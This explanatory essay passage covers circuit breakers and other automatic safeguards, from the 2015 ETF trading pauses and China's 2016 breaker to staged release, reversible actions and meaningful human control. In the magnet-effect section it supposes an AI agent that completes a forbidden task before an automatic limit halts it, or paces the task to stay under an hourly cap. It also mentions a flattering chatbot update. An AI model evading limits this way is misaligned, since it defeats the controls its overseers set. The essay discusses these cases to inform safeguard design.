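After the flash crash, US regulators and exchanges developed a circuit breaker for individual shares called limit up-limit down. As Gerig and Murphy explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (2016), it sets a band around a share's average price over the last five minutes. For the most traded shares, the band is usually 5 per cent either way, and twice that just after the opening. If the price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

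Prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, and these bands triggered 1,278 halts. Of those, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Most such products are funds that hold many companies' shares and trade like shares themselves. Gerig and Murphy found that a surge in trading and a shortage of standing orders each made a trading halt in a fund more likely.

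Many of these falls did not reflect what the funds were worth. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that follow the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the price of the futures, while the third deviated wildly and had its trading paused twice. A pause protected anyone about to sell the third fund at a bad price.

But one pause was often not enough. Of the 462 funds in that analysis, 90 paused at least once, and 50 of those paused more than four times. One paused 11 times, so its owners could not trade it for at least 55 minutes. FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports that the SEC's staff also found that narrow price bands on the exchange NYSE Arca limited how quickly funds could rebound after a halt. The bands were meant to prevent false prices but helped to keep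 some of them in place.

#### The trip that did not trip

A separate automatic limit would have paused the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 per cent. That morning, the largest fund tracking the index fell by 7.8 per cent, and the shares it held fell by 8 per cent. But the official index fell by only 5.2 per cent, so the limit did not pause trading.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's summary, explains the difference. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, so it still contained Friday's closing prices for the many shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. The designers had foreseen a fall of 7 per cent, but when it came, the index was partly based on out-of-date prices.

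It isn't clear that this did any harm. The largest fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute pause might have delayed the recovery. But the same fault could have prevented a pause on a day when prices kept falling.

#### Selling into a market without buyers

Investors can also use stop orders to set their own automatic limits. InvestmentNews describes an adviser, Theodore Feight, whose orders were meant to sell after a fall of 15 per cent but were filled only after a fall of about 30 per cent. His clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening, although most prices had largely recovered by midday.

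Feight's orders detected the right effect, but selling was the wrong response because it pushes the price down further when there are few buyers. McDermid makes the related point that engineers have to show that a machine's automatic shutdown is itself safe. A self-driving car that detects a fault should pull over before it stops, and a ship may have to keep sailing for days until it reaches port.

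### China's four-day circuit breaker

At the start of January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 per cent.

China's stock market circuit breaker closed the market twice in its first week. On Thursday 7 January, the index reached the 7 per cent limit one minute after trading resumed from a 15-minute halt, the German broadcaster DW reported. The market had been open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the mechanism that day, and its spokesman said "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect". In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts and investors blamed the trigger levels, which they said were too low and too close together.

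The spacing mattered because traders could see the second limit coming. Once trading resumed at 5 per cent down, anyone who needed cash that day knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. Each of them therefore had good reason to sell at once, and their selling brought the closure nearer. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) calls this a magnet effect, in which a limit draws in trades as the price approaches it. The regulator maintained that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump, and since prices were already falling, nobody can say how far they would have fallen without it.

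Breakers do not always have this effect. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which a circuit breaker and a price limit with the same settings curbed falls about equally well. But simulated traders respond only as programmed, and the paper cites earlier work in which traders hurried to sell before an index-wide breaker tripped.

The magnet effect could also arise outside finance. If a platform suspends any account that sends 1,000 messages an hour, spammers will send 999. An AI agent that plans ahead might do the most valuable part of a forbidden task before an automatic limit halts it, or spread the task over several hours to stay under an hourly limit.

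### Where to set the threshold

For example, a company's chatbot might normally grant an average of 100 refunds an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of hourly totals fall between 80 and 120. The company wants to halt it when refunds are abnormally high. The table assumes that hourly totals follow a bell curve and don't depend on one another.

| | Trip at 140 refunds an hour | Trip at 180 refunds an hour |
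| --- | --- | --- |
| False trips in normal operation | About 200 a year | About one every three or four years |
| Average time to catch a fault that adds 30 refunds an hour | About 3 hours | Almost a week |
| Time to catch a fault that adds 500 refunds an hour | Within an hour | Within an hour |

The higher threshold is enough to catch large faults like Knight's, and it causes almost no disruption. To catch the small fault quickly, the company has to accept a false trip every other day. Staff who restart the chatbot that often will soon do it without checking why it stopped.

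A system can respond to the lower threshold with something milder than a halt, as some of the proposed laws do with their graduated measures. The American price bands already do this. When a share reaches the edge of its band, trading can continue within the band for 15 seconds before a pause. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that most of these episodes ended within the 15 seconds, so a full pause would usually have been unnecessary.

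Even so, prices often returned to the earlier band after a pause. Moise and Flaherty suggest that many pauses came from a brief shortage of orders rather than a change in what a company was worth. These pauses may still have protected someone from a bad price. Other pauses were mistakes. In 2016 the SEC approved a change to how the bands use opening prices to prevent pauses "not indicative of extraordinary volatility", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*.

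### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a few users and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. This reduces the harm per hour while people are still learning how the system behaves. It can also reveal effects that nobody foresaw, because users may complain about things the company didn't think to measure.

If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that it affects at least one of the first n is

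1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company first releases a system to 10,000 users, a fault that affects one user in 1,000 is practically certain to appear. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing, but it would harm 5,000 people if the company then released the system to 500 million. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears, which may not happen if users like it, as the small group who first tried OpenAI's flattering update did.

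A small test group may also behave differently from the public. If Microsoft had offered Tay to a thousand invited guests, they would probably not have organised an attack. Some effects also appear only once everyone has the new version, as with Facebook's ranking formula.

Knight released its software in stages too, adding it to a few servers a day from 27 July. This taught the company very little, because the new code had no relevant orders to process until the trading programme it served began on 1 August. The first real test therefore came on all the servers at once. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have found the server the technician missed.

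Staged release also lets people outside the first stage serve as a comparison. American exchanges applied their price bands to the larger shares from April 2013 and to the rest from August. Moise and Flaherty looked at cancelled trades, a rough measure of erroneous ones. During the first stage, they found that these became less common both among the larger shares and among the shares that did not have bands yet, so something other than the bands was probably responsible. Over both stages, they found no reduction compared with the simpler trips that the bands had replaced.

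### Keeping actions reversible

A delay before an action becomes final gives people time to undo it. If a system does harm at a rate r, someone stops it after a time T, and staff can cancel every action for a time d after the system takes it, the lasting harm is

r × (T − d) if T is longer than d, and otherwise nothing.

An agent that wrongly deletes ten files a minute for three hours destroys 1,800 files. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a day, the owner can recover all of them, even if the agent is stopped no sooner. Such a delay also helps with failures whose causes or effects nobody foresaw, as long as somebody notices them before the delay ends.

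After the flash crash, the exchanges relied on being able to reverse trades. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors had made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator met and agreed to cancel all of these trades, Moise and Flaherty write. No trip had prevented them, and a human could not have judged each one as it happened.

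Cancelling trades had drawbacks too. An investor who sold at a 59 per cent discount got no relief, while one who sold at 60 per cent got everything back. A trader who bought during the panic could lose the purchase after already selling the shares to someone else. Buyers who expect regulators to cancel their trades may stay away from the next panic, when they are most needed.

Many actions cannot be made reversible. Nobody can make a reader forget a message or an attacker forget a stolen password. Other actions, such as intercepting a missile, cannot wait a day. A delay also doesn't help when people discover a fault only after the delay ends, as with the access flaw that spread to more than 170 apps before anyone caught it. The main drawback of a delay is that correct actions have to wait too, so a company might delay only large payments and permanent deletions and let the agent do everything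 else immediately.

### Meaningful human control

With all four limits, people make the important decisions before the system acts. Some philosophers think that this can be a fuller kind of control than a hand on the switch. Researchers have taken the phrase "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate and applied it to cars, surgical robots and content moderation. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that a system must meet to be under such control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate them:

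- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects, and its behaviour can be traced back to that understanding.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes. Similarly, a system that tracks human reasons would change its behaviour when those reasons change and ignore what is irrelevant to them.

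Knight's software failed the tracking condition because it kept sending orders after customers had the shares they wanted, when the reason for sending them no longer applied. One part of Knight's systems registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the part that was sending them. Knight also failed the tracing condition, because nobody there understood what the eighth server would do. The company had the power to intervene, since it could have disconnected the software at any time, but it did not have meaningful control.

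The five-second pause in the futures market comes much closer to meeting both conditions, although nobody intervened. It responded to a lack of buyers, which was a good reason to stop, and the people who had set its limits understood what it would do. China's breaker could be traced to the regulator just as easily, but it responded only to the level of the index, and the regulator had not understood how traders would react to it.

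#### Can anyone measure it?

Critics cited by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the context in which a system operates, and gives designers no concrete guidance. The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons count when, for example, a passenger late for a flight wants a self-driving car to hurry and a cyclist ahead wants it to keep its distance. It also isn't clear how much understanding is "proper" for tracing. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had processes to comply with the SEC's rule on risk controls. Investigators could easily trace responsibility to him on paper, but the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

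To make the theory more practical, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that designers can work towards:

1. The system has an explicit domain in which it may operate, with moral as well as technical boundaries.
2. The people and the AI agents in the system have compatible representations of what is going on.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
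4. Clear links connect what the AI agents do to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property is a limit on scope that is partly moral. A hammer can drive nails or injure someone, but only driving nails is an acceptable use. The third property would count against a company that blames a supervisor for a crash without having given them the means to prevent it. Uber's operator in Tempe is a mixed case because she could have watched the road, but the car alerted her too late for her to prevent the crash.

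These properties are easier to discuss in a design meeting than tracking and tracing are, but they are not measurements. The researchers arrived at them by brainstorming and sorting ideas, and illustrated them with self-driving cars and software that scores job interviews. Van den Hoven was one of the researchers, so the proposal is not an independent test of his theory. Others have developed ways to quantify some of the factors, mainly for automated vehicles.

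Engineers could test part of the tracking condition directly by treating a system like the thermometer. They would check that its behaviour changes when they change a fact that ought to matter, and stays the same when they change one that ought not to. Knight could have sent its software a completed order and checked whether the software stopped. An employer could play the same interview answers in two different accents and compare the scores. Such tests are easy to run, but like trips, they cover only the reasons somebody thought to include.
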